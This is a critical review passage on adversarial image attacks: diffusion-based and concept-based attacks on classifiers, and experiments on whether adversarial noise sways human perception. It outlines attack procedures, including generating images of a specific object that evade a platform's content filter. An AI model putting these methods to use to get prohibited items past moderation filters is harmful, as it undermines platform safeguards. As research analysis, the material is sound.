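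Twenty participants looked for flipped labels among 50 digits from each attack. They flagged 425 of 1,000 cases for the attack of Song and colleagues and 102 of 1,000 for AdvDiff. Song and colleagues had reported a success rate of 85.2% against a robust digit classifier, so their own workers can have rejected at most about 15% of the images, far fewer than the participants flagged. The two studies attacked different networks, and people told to look for flipped labels may find more of them than people who only name the digit.

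Collins, French and colleagues (2025) deliberately add content from the target class in *NatADiff*. They build on the observation that classifiers often misjudge ordinary photographs because of misleading context. For example, a network that associates sharks with the sea may not recognize a shark lying on sand. To make a burger that a classifier takes for a banana, they guide a diffusion model partly with the prompt "burger" and partly with "banana and burger". They also average the classifier's outputs over several transformed copies of the image, which cancels much of the fine noise that could otherwise fool the classifier.

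Images made using the classifier ResNet-50 caused errors in eight other classifiers on an average of 51.8% of attempts with random target classes, and 64.3% with the most similar class as the target. AdvDiff-style guidance reached 31.4% and 38.9%, respectively. These rates count any wrong label, not only the target, and may include errors that have little to do with the attack. With random targets, the AdvDiff-style images caused errors at similar rates whichever classifier the attacker had used, which suggests that the other classifiers would have mislabeled some of the diffusion model's images anyway.

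If NatADiff's images contain visible pieces of banana, that would explain why they transfer so well to other classifiers, since every competent classifier can detect banana. "Burger" may then no longer be the only right answer, depending on what people see in the images. Collins and colleagues judged the images with automated scores, which do not measure what people see.

### An attack as a product of two probabilities

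A class-level attacker can't guarantee that the generated dog will be a particular dog. For that, the attacker needs a way to measure how closely a new picture's content matches that of given pictures. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, 2023) provides one by rewriting the classic attack in terms of probabilities.

A classic attacker minimises a sum of two terms, $D(x_{\text{ori}}, x) + c\,f(x, y_{\text{tar}})$. The first is the distance from the original image, and the second is the classifier's loss for the target class with a weight $c$. Suppose the attacker follows the gradient of this sum but adds some random noise at every step, a procedure known as Langevin dynamics. The process then does not settle on a single best image. It keeps moving and, in the long run, visits each image with a probability proportional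 to $\exp(-D - cf)$. This expression splits into two factors:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}}, y_{\text{tar}}) \;\propto\; \underbrace{e^{-c f(x, y_{\text{tar}})}}_{p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid y_{\text{tar}})} \;\cdot\; \underbrace{e^{-D(x_{\text{ori}}, x)}}_{p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid x_{\text{ori}})}.$$

The victim distribution $p_{\text{vic}}$ is high for images that the attacked classifier assigns to the target class. The distance distribution $p_{\text{dis}}$ is high for images close to the original. An adversarial example is a sample from their product, the adversarial distribution, so it must be reasonably likely under both.

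If $D$ is the squared L2 norm, the distance distribution is a Gaussian bell curve centred on the original image. Limiting pixel distance is therefore one of many ways to define which images count as similar. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik replaced the Gaussian with a generative model. For digits, they trained the model on rotated, rescaled and distorted copies of the original, because they judged that such changes preserve a digit's meaning. For photographs, they took a diffusion model already trained on many images and fine-tuned it on the one original. Either model can assign a high probability to an image with the same content but very different pixels. Fazlija and colleagues tested this method as AdvPP and found that its images came closest to passing for unaltered photographs but rarely fooled the robust classifier.

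The product also helps explain why adversarial examples sometimes resemble the target class. When Zhang, Zhang and Wischik sampled from the victim distribution alone, an ordinary digit classifier produced indistinct shapes, while a robust one produced legible digits. Attacking a robust classifier therefore pulls the image toward something a person would also recognise as the target.

### From one photograph to one dog

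Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, changed one symbol in the formula. They replaced the original image $x_{\text{ori}}$ with a concept $\mathcal{C}_{\text{ori}}$, represented in practice by a set of images:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x \mid \mathcal{C}_{\text{ori}}, y_{\text{tar}}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{vic}}(x \mid y_{\text{tar}})\; p_{\text{dis}}(x \mid \mathcal{C}_{\text{ori}}).$$

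The attacker defines the concept by choosing a set of images. If the set contains a single image, the method is the same as the earlier one. With many pictures of one corgi, the distance distribution covers that corgi in different poses and places, and with pictures of many corgis, it covers the breed.

For a single corgi, the procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a handful of photographs of the dog.
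2. Fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion XL on them, and use scene descriptions written by the language model GPT-4o to generate 30 more pictures of the dog in varied poses and surroundings.
3. Fine-tune a second diffusion model on the enlarged set. This model is the distance distribution.
4. Generate new pictures with it while nudging each step toward the target class.
5. Draw ten pictures and keep the one for which the classifier ranks the target class highest.

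Several of the ten pictures often tie, usually because the classifier ranks the target class first for all of them. The conservative strategy then keeps the tied picture with the lowest target probability, to stay close to the concept, while the aggressive strategy keeps the one with the highest.

Zhang and colleagues expect the larger set to help because a single photograph of a corgi has little in common with anything the classifier would call a pizza. The distance distribution then barely overlaps with the victim distribution, and the attacker has to choose between keeping the dog and fooling the classifier. A distribution over images of the dog in every pose and place is broader, so some of its images may do both.

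### What a wider concept does in one dimension

An example with invented numbers shows what this argument establishes. Let every image be a point on a line. The victim distribution is a Gaussian centred at 4 with a spread (standard deviation) of 1, and the concept is a Gaussian centred at 0 with a spread of $s$. The overlap is the area under the product of the two curves, and the product is itself a Gaussian once rescaled:

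$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi(1+s^2)}}\; e^{-\frac{16}{2(1+s^2)}}, \qquad \text{mean of the product} = \frac{4s^2}{1+s^2}.$$

Suppose also that the classifier outputs the target class for any point above 3.

| | Narrow concept ($s = 0.5$) | Wide concept ($s = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the victim distribution | 0.0006 | 0.036 |
| Mean of the adversarial distribution | 0.8 | 3.2 |
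| Spread of the adversarial distribution | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Share of samples that fool the classifier | Under one in a million | 59% |

Widening the concept raises the overlap about sixtyfold and makes the attack work. It also moves the typical adversarial example from 0.8 to 3.2, which is most of the way to the victim's centre.

Whether the example at 3.2 still shows the corgi depends on why the distribution is wider. In both columns, the mean lies 1.6 spreads from the concept's centre. If pictures of this corgi vary with a spread of 2, the example at 3.2 is as typical of the dog as the one at 0.8 was under the narrow distribution. But if the true spread is 0.5 and the model learned a spread of 2 because some generated training pictures showed slightly different corgis, the example lies 6.4 true spreads away and shows a different dog. The overlap is the same in both cases, so a larger overlap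 alone is not evidence that the concept has been preserved.

### Two theorems in opposite directions

Zhang and colleagues support their argument with two theorems about the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\log p(x) - \log q(x)\big].$$

It is zero if $p$ and $q$ are the same. Because it averages over samples from $p$ only, swapping the two distributions generally changes the result.

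The first theorem concerns $KL(p_{\text{vic}} \| p_{\text{dis}})$. Let the distance distribution have the form $p_{\text{dis}}(x) \propto \exp(-\beta D(x, \mu))$, where $\mu$ is the centre of the concept and a smaller $\beta$ means a wider distribution. The proof takes the derivative with respect to $\beta$:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta} KL(p_{\text{vic}} \| p_{\text{dis}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{vic}}}[D(x,\mu)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{dis}}}[D(x,\mu)].$$

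The derivative is positive, and widening the concept reduces the divergence, as long as samples from the victim distribution lie farther from the concept's centre, on average, than samples from the concept itself. In the example on the line, the divergence falls from 32.8 to 2.3 as the spread grows from 0.5 to 2, and it keeps falling until the spread reaches about 4.1, when the typical adversarial example is at 3.8. The theorem therefore gives the attacker no reason to stop widening the concept before the images no longer show the dog.

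The second theorem concerns the opposite direction, $KL(p_{\text{dis}} \| p_{\text{vic}})$. It gives a formula for the difference between a concept distribution $p^{(1)}_{\text{dis}}$ and a single-image distribution $p^{(2)}_{\text{dis}}$:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^{(1)}_{\text{dis}}}\big[\log p^{(1)}_{\text{dis}}(x) - c\log p(y_{\text{tar}} \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^{(2)}_{\text{dis}}}\big[\log p^{(2)}_{\text{dis}}(x) - c\log p(y_{\text{tar}} \mid x)\big].$$

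The formula is useful because the victim distribution's unknown normalising constant cancels out, so researchers can estimate $\Delta$ from samples. A negative value would mean that the concept distribution is closer to the victim distribution, but neither this theorem nor the first implies that $\Delta$ is negative. In the example on the line, the divergence in this direction rises slightly, from 8.3 to 8.8, while the divergence in the first theorem falls steeply.

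The sign of $\Delta$ is therefore an empirical question. Zhang and colleagues estimated it for 26 objects, averaging over 30 target classes for each. All 26 averages were negative, from about −219 to −12,402. For four objects, the reported spread was larger than the magnitude of the average, and for one of these the average was −326 and the spread 2,812. If that spread is a standard deviation over the 30 classes, the estimate must have been positive for at least one class.

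The large negative values probably have little to do with the classifier. The attack used a weight $c$ of 30. If the estimates did too, making the target class 22,000 times as probable would change $\Delta$ by only about 300. In that case, differences in the thousands must come mainly from the $\log p_{\text{dis}}$ terms, which fall when a distribution spreads over more varied pictures, whether or not those pictures look more like the target. Zhang and colleagues also subtract the log probability that the original, general-purpose diffusion model assigns to each picture. The density terms then measure how far fine-tuning has moved each model from the original, and a model trained on a single photograph may have moved further.

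### Twenty-six objects and thirty wrong labels

The attack experiment is better evidence. It paired 26 objects with 30 target classes, and each method had to make one image for each of the 780 pairs. The objects came from DreamBooth, a public collection with a few photographs each of particular dogs, cats, toys, shoes and household items. The target classes were chosen at random from ImageNet and included goldfish, ambulance and pizza. An attack succeeded if ResNet-50 ranked the target class first.

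The comparison included the recolouring attack NCF, the diffusion attacks DiffAttack and ACA, and the single-image version of the new method. In the table, "same item" is the rate at which human annotators said the picture showed the original object. CLIP similarity compares the codes of the new picture and the original. The last column gives each method's best result on eight other classifiers. An attack counted as successful if the target class was among the top five answers.

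| Method | ResNet-50 fooled | Same item | CLIP similarity | Best top-5 transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 1.15% | 18.59% | 0.873 | 1.41% |
| ACA | 6.03% | 28.08% | 0.786 | 2.05% |
| DiffAttack | 84.23% | 75.77% | 0.809 | 8.33% |
| Single image | 59.23% | 80.41% | 0.858 | 3.97% |
| Concept, conservative | 97.82% | 96.54% | 0.828 | 3.85% |
| Concept, aggressive | 97.82% | 88.08% | 0.804 | 11.54% |

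The attack succeeded more often when it was based on a concept instead of a single image. Both versions generated ten images and kept the best, but the gain is even larger without that selection. When each version generated only one image, the success rate was 26.03% for the single-image attack and 81.41% for the concept-based attack.

The concept attack's lead over DiffAttack is less secure. On ResNet-50, it depends on choosing among ten images, since a single image did slightly worse than DiffAttack's 84.23%. When Zhang and colleagues attacked ViT-Base, a different kind of network, the concept attack reached 85.51% with ten images, compared with 81.41% for DiffAttack.

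With ten draws, the single-image version succeeded 59.23% of the time. If each draw had an independent 26.03% chance, the figure would be about 95%, so some combinations of object and target must be much harder than others. Some also look easy, such as a remote-controlled toy car with the target "sports car", a label that many people would accept, but a few such pairs among 780 hardly change the averages.

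### Few other classifiers made the same mistake

The images seldom transferred to other classifiers. The aggressive strategy's highest success rate was 11.54%, on DenseNet-161, and this counted any image for which the target class was among the top five predictions. When the target had to be the top prediction, the highest rate was 2.82%.

Zhang and colleagues also explain this in terms of overlapping distributions. Each classifier has its own victim distribution, so the region where the corgi distribution overlaps with one classifier's pizza distribution may lie outside another's. Images that contain an actual pizza would lie where the victim distributions overlap. NatADiff moves its images in that direction, but Zhang and colleagues avoid this because an image that takes on the features of a pizza may no longer show the same dog. The two strategies suggest the same trade-off, since the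 aggressive one transferred better but annotators recognised the object in fewer of its images.

The poor transfer is a weakness of the attack, but it is also evidence that the attack causes genuine errors. If most of the images looked like their target classes, other competent classifiers should also have assigned them to those classes.

Adversarial training gave little protection. The attack succeeded on 94.23% of attempts against a robust version of ResNet-50, 3.6 percentage points less than against the ordinary one. This is unsurprising because these images have no original from which to measure a small pixel change. Images computed on the robust model transferred somewhat better, placing the target class among the top five predictions 15.38% of the time at best. This fits the earlier observation that robust classifiers pull images toward recognisable features of the target. Images computed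 on the ordinary ResNet-50 met the same top-five criterion between 3.7% and 6.4% of the time on three adversarially trained models from other families.

These success rates measure a slightly different task from the one a practical attacker would face. Zhang and colleagues imagine someone advertising a prohibited item on a second-hand platform. Buyers have to recognise the exact item, and the platform's filter has to miss it. Any harmless label would do, which makes the task easier than forcing the filter to choose a specific label. But the attacker is unlikely to have the filter's weights, and the success rates above 90% all depend on having them.

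### What the annotators judged

Zhang and colleagues hired five annotators for the human test. The annotators saw two images side by side and said whether they showed the "same item". Their written instructions were to say yes if the overall shape matched, to ignore added or missing accessories, and to say no if the colour differed enough to affect recognition.

These rules follow from the definition of the concept, but they favour some methods over others. NCF works by changing colours, so the colour rule puts it at a direct disadvantage. The accessories rule helps any method that adds things to the picture. A corgi in a pizza costume could pass as the same corgi, although the classifier's answer of "pizza" would then be less absurd.

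The attacker wants the classifier to be wrong and the person to be right about the same image, so this result can be combined with the success rate on ResNet-50 to estimate how often both happen. If both rates cover all 780 images, the conservative strategy achieved this on between 94.4% and 96.5% of them, and the aggressive one on between 85.9% and 88.1%. The range is 60.0% to 75.8% for DiffAttack and 39.6% to 59.2% for the single-image version. Even the lowest estimate for the concept attack is well above the highest for the other two methods.

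Zhang and colleagues write that both strategies outperform the other methods on their measures of similarity and image quality, but on CLIP similarity the conservative strategy ranks third and the aggressive one fifth. NCF ranks first, although annotators accepted fewer than a fifth of its pictures. CLIP similarity is a poor measure for this attack because it compares whole pictures and the attack changes the pose and background by design, but the scores still contradict the paper's claim.

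The two strategies lead on all seven automated measures of image quality. But the adversarial images also score higher than the real photographs on two of them, so those two measures may reflect the polish of generated pictures more than realism.

These results do not show that the manipulation goes unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their images are exceedingly difficult to detect, but the annotators confirmed only that the object was recognisable and did not judge whether a picture looked generated or altered. To go unnoticed, an image must also look genuine, and in a test by Fazlija and colleagues, people rated the single-image version's pictures as clearly less genuine than real photographs. The concept version may do better, since its pictures score higher on quality, but it would need the same kind of test.

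The study also has no "same item" rate for ordinary pictures of the objects in new poses. Annotators might reject some of those too, especially if Stable Diffusion XL generated them with a detail wrong. Without that baseline, readers cannot tell whether the 3.5% of cases that failed under the conservative strategy lost the object because of the attack or because the generator had never learned it properly.

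## Small perturbations that shift human choices

A generated picture of a corgi is meant to fool only the classifier, and a person should still see a corgi. Attackers who use pixel-bounded noise usually expect the same. In studies published in 2018 and 2023, researchers at Google and elsewhere tested whether such noise also affects people. Participants chose between two answers, and the researchers measured how often the noise pushed them toward the one the attacker wanted. It did so more often than expected by chance, but the effect was small and appeared only in experiments designed to reveal it.

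### Noise computed on ten networks at once

Noise that fools one network usually has no structure that a person can recognise, even when magnified. Elsayed and colleagues wanted noise that might also work on people, so they computed it on ten ImageNet networks at once. They combined the networks' probabilities $P_k$ for a class $y$ into one:

$$P_{\text{ens}}(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \log P_k(y \mid x)\right).$$

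They then took repeated gradient steps to raise this probability for the target class. Because the formula averages logarithms, a single network that assigns the target almost no probability lowers the result sharply, so the attacker has to fool all ten networks.

An example with invented numbers shows why this might matter for people. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of a part of length 1 that all the networks share and a part of length 3 that is specific to that network. With one network, the attacker mostly follows the specific part. If the specific parts are unrelated, averaging over ten networks shrinks them to $3/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.95, while the shared part stays at 1. The shared part is more likely to reflect a real difference between dogs and cats, such as the shape of the muzzle.

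But networks can also share features that people ignore. All ten trained on ImageNet and use designs from the Inception and ResNet families, so the averaging also preserves quirks common to these families.

The direct evidence that more networks make the noise more recognisable is informal. Elsayed and colleagues took a photograph of a cat that already looked a little like a dog and perturbed it toward "dog" using between one and ten networks. By their own judgement, the result looked more like a dog when they used more networks, but this was one hand-picked image that was not part of the experiment. In other images, they noticed that the noise broke up some outlines, sharpened others and altered textures. Some of its effect also came from dark areas, where a small change is easier to see.

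These observations make it harder to distinguish noise from a change in concept. An attacker who makes a cat's coat look more like a dog's has changed something a person can name, even if the attacker used a gradient to compute the change and kept it within a limit on pixel changes.

Elsayed and colleagues also placed a blurring layer in front of the networks. People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, so the layer blurs the image increasingly toward its edges, following measurements of the macaque visual system. This stops the attack from relying on detail that the eye would miss. They suspected that the layer was important, but Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues later found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) that it was not essential, and they could not detect a reliably strong benefit from it.

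### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

People name clear photographs almost perfectly, which leaves little room to measure a small influence, so Elsayed and colleagues made the task hard. Each of 38 participants sat 61 cm from a screen and looked at a cross. An image appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast patterns of 20 milliseconds each, which cut short further processing of the image. The participant then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons. Each session used one pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage.

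The table shows the four kinds of image in a session about cats and dogs.

| Condition | Example | Is the right answer available? | Largest change per value (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | A cat | Yes | 0 |
| Adversarial | A cat with noise computed for "dog" | Yes | 32 |
| Flipped | A cat with the same noise turned upside down | Yes | 32 |
| No right answer | An aeroplane with noise computed for "dog" | No | 40 |

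The flipped noise has the same strength and nearly the same statistics as the adversarial noise, but it no longer lines up with the picture. It changed the answers of two test networks on at most 1.5% of images, while the adversarial noise fooled those networks on 57% to 89%. If people made more mistakes only because noise makes a picture harder to see, both kinds of noise should have increased their mistakes about equally.

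In each group, most people were less accurate with adversarial noise than with flipped noise: 22 of the 35 who judged cats and dogs, 16 of the 24 who judged spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who judged vegetables. Veerabadran and colleagues report that average error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher with adversarial noise. These 91 results come from only 38 people, most of whom took part in more than one group, so they are not fully independent.

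Flipping the noise is an imperfect control because it also changes which parts of the image the noise covers. Noise that covers a cat's face may cover the carpet once flipped, making the face easier to see. Veerabadran and colleagues checked this by giving 50 other people unlimited time to tell the cats from the dogs. These participants still made more errors with adversarial noise (13.5% against 8.9%), so part of the original effect may come from noise that hid the animal. The noise budget was also 32 levels, four times the usual 8.

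The condition with no right answer avoids this problem. If the picture shows an aeroplane and the choices are "dog" and "cat", the noise cannot work by hiding a cat's features, and merely degrading the picture gives no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat". Participants nevertheless chose the attacker's class significantly more than half the time in all three groups, and the effect was strongest for spiders and snakes. The bias was significant among quick responses but not among slow ones. This bias is the best evidence in the 2018 study that the noise carries information about a particular class.

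The 2018 and 2023 studies are only partly independent, because Experiment 1 in the 2023 article uses the 2018 data. It also has 38 participants, with 35, 24 and 32 in the three groups, and according to the article's data statement, Elsayed and colleagues originally presented the experiment. The new evidence in the 2023 article begins with Experiment 2.

### Two versions of the same photograph

Veerabadran and colleagues wanted to use fainter noise and let people look for as long as they liked. Under those conditions, someone shown a noisy picture of a cat answers "cat". They therefore showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. Both versions show the same thing, so only the noise can make one look more like a cat than the other.

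They computed the noise on six networks, with limits of 2, 4, 8 or 16 intensity levels. At each step they also rotated, resized and shifted the image at random, so that the noise would still work on different screens and from different angles. Each participant judged 96 pairs online, plus eight easy ones to check that they were paying attention.

| | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
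| Participants | 389 | 396 | 389 |
| Photograph | A cat | Something else, such as an omelette | Something else, such as an omelette |
| Version A | Noise computed to raise "cat" | Noise computed for "cat" | Noise computed for "cat" |
| Version B | Noise computed to lower "cat" | The same noise, mirrored left to right | Noise computed for "truck" |
| Question | Which is more cat-like? | Which is more cat-like? | Which is more cat-like? In other blocks, which is more truck-like? |
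| Choices in the predicted direction, above 50% (95% interval) | 3 to 5 points | 5 to 7 points | 5 to 7 points |
| Share of variance, partial η² | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Main weakness | One version may just look sharper | One version may look more distorted | The question is odd |

The table uses cats throughout, but each experiment tested different classes on four groups of about 100 people. The bias was above chance in all twelve groups and grew with the strength of the noise.

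Experiment 4 has the strongest design because participants answered opposite questions about the same pair. Someone who always picked the sharper, noisier or more striking version would be right about one question and wrong about the other, scoring 50%. To score higher, participants had to connect the noise with the class in the question. In Experiment 3, people found the adversarial version more distorted than the mirrored one, but a control experiment indicated that they had not based their choices on this.

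The partial η² values look large for such a small bias because they compare the average bias with the variation among participants. A value of 0.29 therefore reflects how reliably the experiment detected the bias, not how strongly the noise influenced each choice.

At the smallest limit of 2 levels, participants in Experiment 4 chose the version that the noise favoured on 52% of trials, the same rate expected from someone who followed the noise on 4 trials out of 100 and guessed on the rest. A network that was not used to compute the noise chose the favoured version on 85.3% of trials, which is equivalent to following the noise on about 71 trials out of 100 and guessing on the rest.

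The 52% is unlikely to be due to chance. If the four noise levels were equally common, each participant judged 24 pairs at the smallest one. Someone guessing will often score 40% or 60% on 24 pairs, so a two-point shift can't be detected in any one person. But the 389 participants together made more than 9,000 of these judgements, which reduces the margin of error to about one point. Experiments 2 and 3 also found a bias at 2 levels. In all three experiments, the average bias was only about a fifth of the standard deviation among participants (Cohen's $d$ of 0.18 to 0.20).

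Veerabadran and colleagues found little sign that a few odd pictures produced the result. They also compared people with another network, which they had not used to compute the noise. Pictures that biased this network more tended to bias people more too, but the correlations were weak, at 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments.

The design does not control for the effect of its instructions. Participants were told to use their own perception, but also that their answers would be compared with those of a machine doing the same task. This may have encouraged them to look for subtle cues they would otherwise ignore. Even someone who sees nothing cat-like in an omelette may reason that the version with more hair-like streaks is the better answer, and the forced-choice task would count that choice as a bias.

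### Which network makes the more convincing noise

In Experiment 5, Veerabadran and colleagues compared noise from convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image and combine the results layer by layer, with noise from self-attention networks, which can directly relate distant parts of an image. They used each type of network to push the same photograph toward the same class, with changes of up to 16 levels, and asked 396 people which version looked more like that class. Participants favoured the self-attention version by 10 to 13 percentage points ($d = 0.91$).

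This is the largest effect in the article, but it is harder to interpret. When Veerabadran and colleagues tested the two types of network separately with the design of Experiment 4, people chose the predicted version 51.5% of the time for convolutional networks and 52.5% for self-attention networks, a difference that was not statistically significant. A direct comparison is more sensitive but lacks the safeguard of the opposite question. The self-attention noise had more edges, and people tended to prefer the version with stronger edges. Stronger edges might make a picture look more like a cat, but also more like a bottle or any other object. Asking people which version looked more like an unrelated class would have separated this general effect of edges from an effect specific to the target class.

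### Guessing what a machine would answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, responded to a claim that some images that fool classifiers are "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". They showed participants images that classifiers had got wrong, told them about a machine that sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its label. Five of the eight experiments used abstract images that an evolutionary algorithm had produced from scratch, such as a golden blob that the network AlexNet classified as a bagel.

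Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance, which was above 80% in every experiment. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and calculated how often people agreed with the machine on average.

| Images | Options | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
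|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | Machine's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | Machine's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract patterns, with the question "What is this?" | 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | 8 images for one label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | The 9 other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
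| Photographs with a small patch of noise | Machine's label and a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered surfaces | Machine's label and a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures can differ so much because the first is easy to score highly on. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses gets one match on average, so two matches count as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that blindfolded participants would reach 45% by this method. Zhou and Firestone's participants did far better, at 88% and 90%, but none of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on even half of the images.

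Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using superficial features to rule out options. For example, a classifier had confidently labelled a bright orange curve as a volcano, a label that fits the curve better than most random labels do. To test their suspicion, the researchers selected ten of the patterns and offered other labels that fit equally well, which for the orange curve were lighter, missile and table lamp. Participants given these options agreed with the classifier 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Those who saw the same patterns with random alternatives agreed 49.8% of the time.

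People's agreement with the machine depended on the choice of image as well as the choice of answers. The evolutionary algorithm had produced five patterns for each class, and the network classified all five with similar confidence. In a preliminary study, 100 people picked the patterns that looked most and least like the class. Other participants then agreed with the machine well above chance on the best patterns and below chance on the worst.

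The controls have biases of their own. Dujmović and colleagues chose competing labels that resembled the pattern, which makes the task harder than choosing among typical wrong answers. In another experiment, they used 20 patterns that at least nine out of ten networks classified the same way, after one of the researchers had removed any pattern that looked like its class. People agreed with the networks above chance when the alternatives were random and slightly below chance when they were competitive. Removing those patterns makes sense for a study of truly adversarial images, but it excludes the images on which people and networks would agree most.

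Firestone, who reviewed Dujmović and colleagues' paper for *eLife*, objected that it attacked a stronger claim than he and Zhou had made. They had claimed only that people can extract some information from the images, and the reanalysis supports that. In the published review, he compares the two measures to two ways of judging a diet. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the diet is not totally ineffective, even if the average loss is small.

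The average is the more useful number for an attacker. An image is a poor way to deceive people if only 10% of them would pick the machine's label from a list. Zhou and Firestone doubted that participants recognised most of the objects. They distinguished between looking like something and appearing to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog but people don't mistake it for one.

Their study also leaves open what faint noise does, since it used images with visible patterns or noise. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in the classic noisy panda. Dujmović and colleagues found some support for this doubt. Starting from random pixels, they used gradients to produce coloured static that a single network confidently assigned to a class. Participants saw three such images at a time and had to pick the one that matched a given class. They performed at chance overall,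 and no individual image was matched significantly more often than chance. Single-network noise can therefore be meaningless to people even when it fills the whole picture, which fits the reasoning behind averaging over several networks. That reasoning has limits, though, because people could not recognise the 20 patterns that fooled nearly every network.

### Brain scans without a change in behaviour

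*Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2019) measured both behaviour and brain activity. Fourteen people lay in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and saw 48 images of faces and objects for 300 milliseconds each. Each image appeared in an unaltered version and three noisy ones. Two kinds of noise came from gradient attacks that made a single network label the images "gibbon", and the third was random. Participants pressed a button when two successive images were both animate or both inanimate.

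The noise made no measurable difference to their answers. Average accuracy was 97.5% for unaltered images, 97.7% and 96.6% for the two attacks, and 99.2% for random noise. But with the attacked images, brain activity patterns in several visual areas had a small but significant similarity to the network's patterns for unaltered images. There was no significant similarity when people viewed unaltered or randomly noisy images. Han and colleagues suggest that early visual areas may register adversarial noise and that later processing corrects for it, although their experiment did not test for such a correction.

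This null result does not contradict the small shifts that Veerabadran and colleagues found. The task was so easy that the noise was unlikely to cause errors, and it rarely required the distinction the attack was meant to blur. Half the images were human or animal faces, and a person who mistook a face for a gibbon would still correctly call it animate. The noise also came from one network, not an ensemble. With 14 participants, the 2.6-point gap between 96.6% and 99.2% was well within chance, so a two-point shift could easily have gone undetected.

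### Related tests from 2025 and 2026

As of late 2026, no independent group seems to have repeated the paired-photograph experiments. All seven researchers behind the 2018 study also worked on the 2023 one, so most of the evidence for this effect comes from overlapping teams. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) presents the findings to a general audience without adding a new experiment.

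*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examines a classifier that combines its predictions at several resolutions. When attacks within the usual 8/255 budget fooled this classifier, the altered images "not infrequently" affected human perception in a similar way. This observation is informal, and the tiny photographs in CIFAR-100, the dataset used, can be hard to recognise even before they are altered. Still, it suggests that changes within this budget can alter what people see.

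*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) used brain recordings from people viewing ordinary photographs to test whether faint, targeted changes push network models of the brain in the same directions that real brain responses follow. The changes did so in robust models but not in standard ones. How such noise affects the brain itself remained unknown. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether images contained adversarial noise of 1 to 8 levels. This tested whether they noticed the noise but did not test whether it influenced them.

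Robust classifiers share some features with people, but in the 2026 study by Reznik and colleagues they categorised many of the generated pictures differently. A perturbation can therefore carry over from networks to people even if the two draw the line between cats and dogs in different places, so the shared bias doesn't prove that they categorise images the same way.

### From a biased choice to a deceived viewer

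The paired-photograph experiments show a shift in people's judgements, which is a much weaker effect than putting an image in the wrong category. People made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single images, even with noise of 16 levels. For example, a person still sees an omelette when the noise makes a network classify it as a cat.

A rough calculation shows how both results can be true. A choice rate of 52% means the noise shifts the odds between two equal options from even to about 1.08 to 1. Suppose a buyer would call a boot a boot 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1. If the noise lowers those odds by the same factor, to about 17.5 to 1, the buyer still says "boot" 94.6% of the time. The noise has the most influence when nothing else favours either answer, a situation that the experiments created but shoppers rarely face.

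Small shifts could still matter to someone who reaches many people. If a million shoppers each chose between two equally attractive listings, and 52% picked the one with the altered image, its seller would gain 20,000 extra choices. Veerabadran and colleagues raise a similar concern about effects on whole populations, but their participants judged how cat-like a picture was, not whether they would buy a product or trust a seller. Elsayed and colleagues speculated in 2018 that altering a politician's photograph might make the person seem more or less trustworthy, and Veerabadran and colleagues still listed this as an open question in 2023.

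The small effect also does not prove that people are hard to fool, because the researchers could only compute the noise on networks and hope that it would transfer to people. Elsayed and colleagues note that viewers with unlimited time may be more robust than networks, or may have weaknesses of their own that noise from these networks does not exploit. Reznik and colleagues similarly note that an individual's particular weaknesses may stay hidden because it is so difficult to target one observer directly. An attacker can come closer to targeting people directly by computing the noise on a better substitute, and perturbations computed on robust classifiers have already influenced human answers.

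## Images that change the category people report

Noise computed on ordinary networks changes a few in every hundred choices people make, but noise computed on robust classifiers can change far more. In one experiment, it led most participants to report a different animal from the one in the original photograph.

### Why attacks on robust classifiers draw visible features

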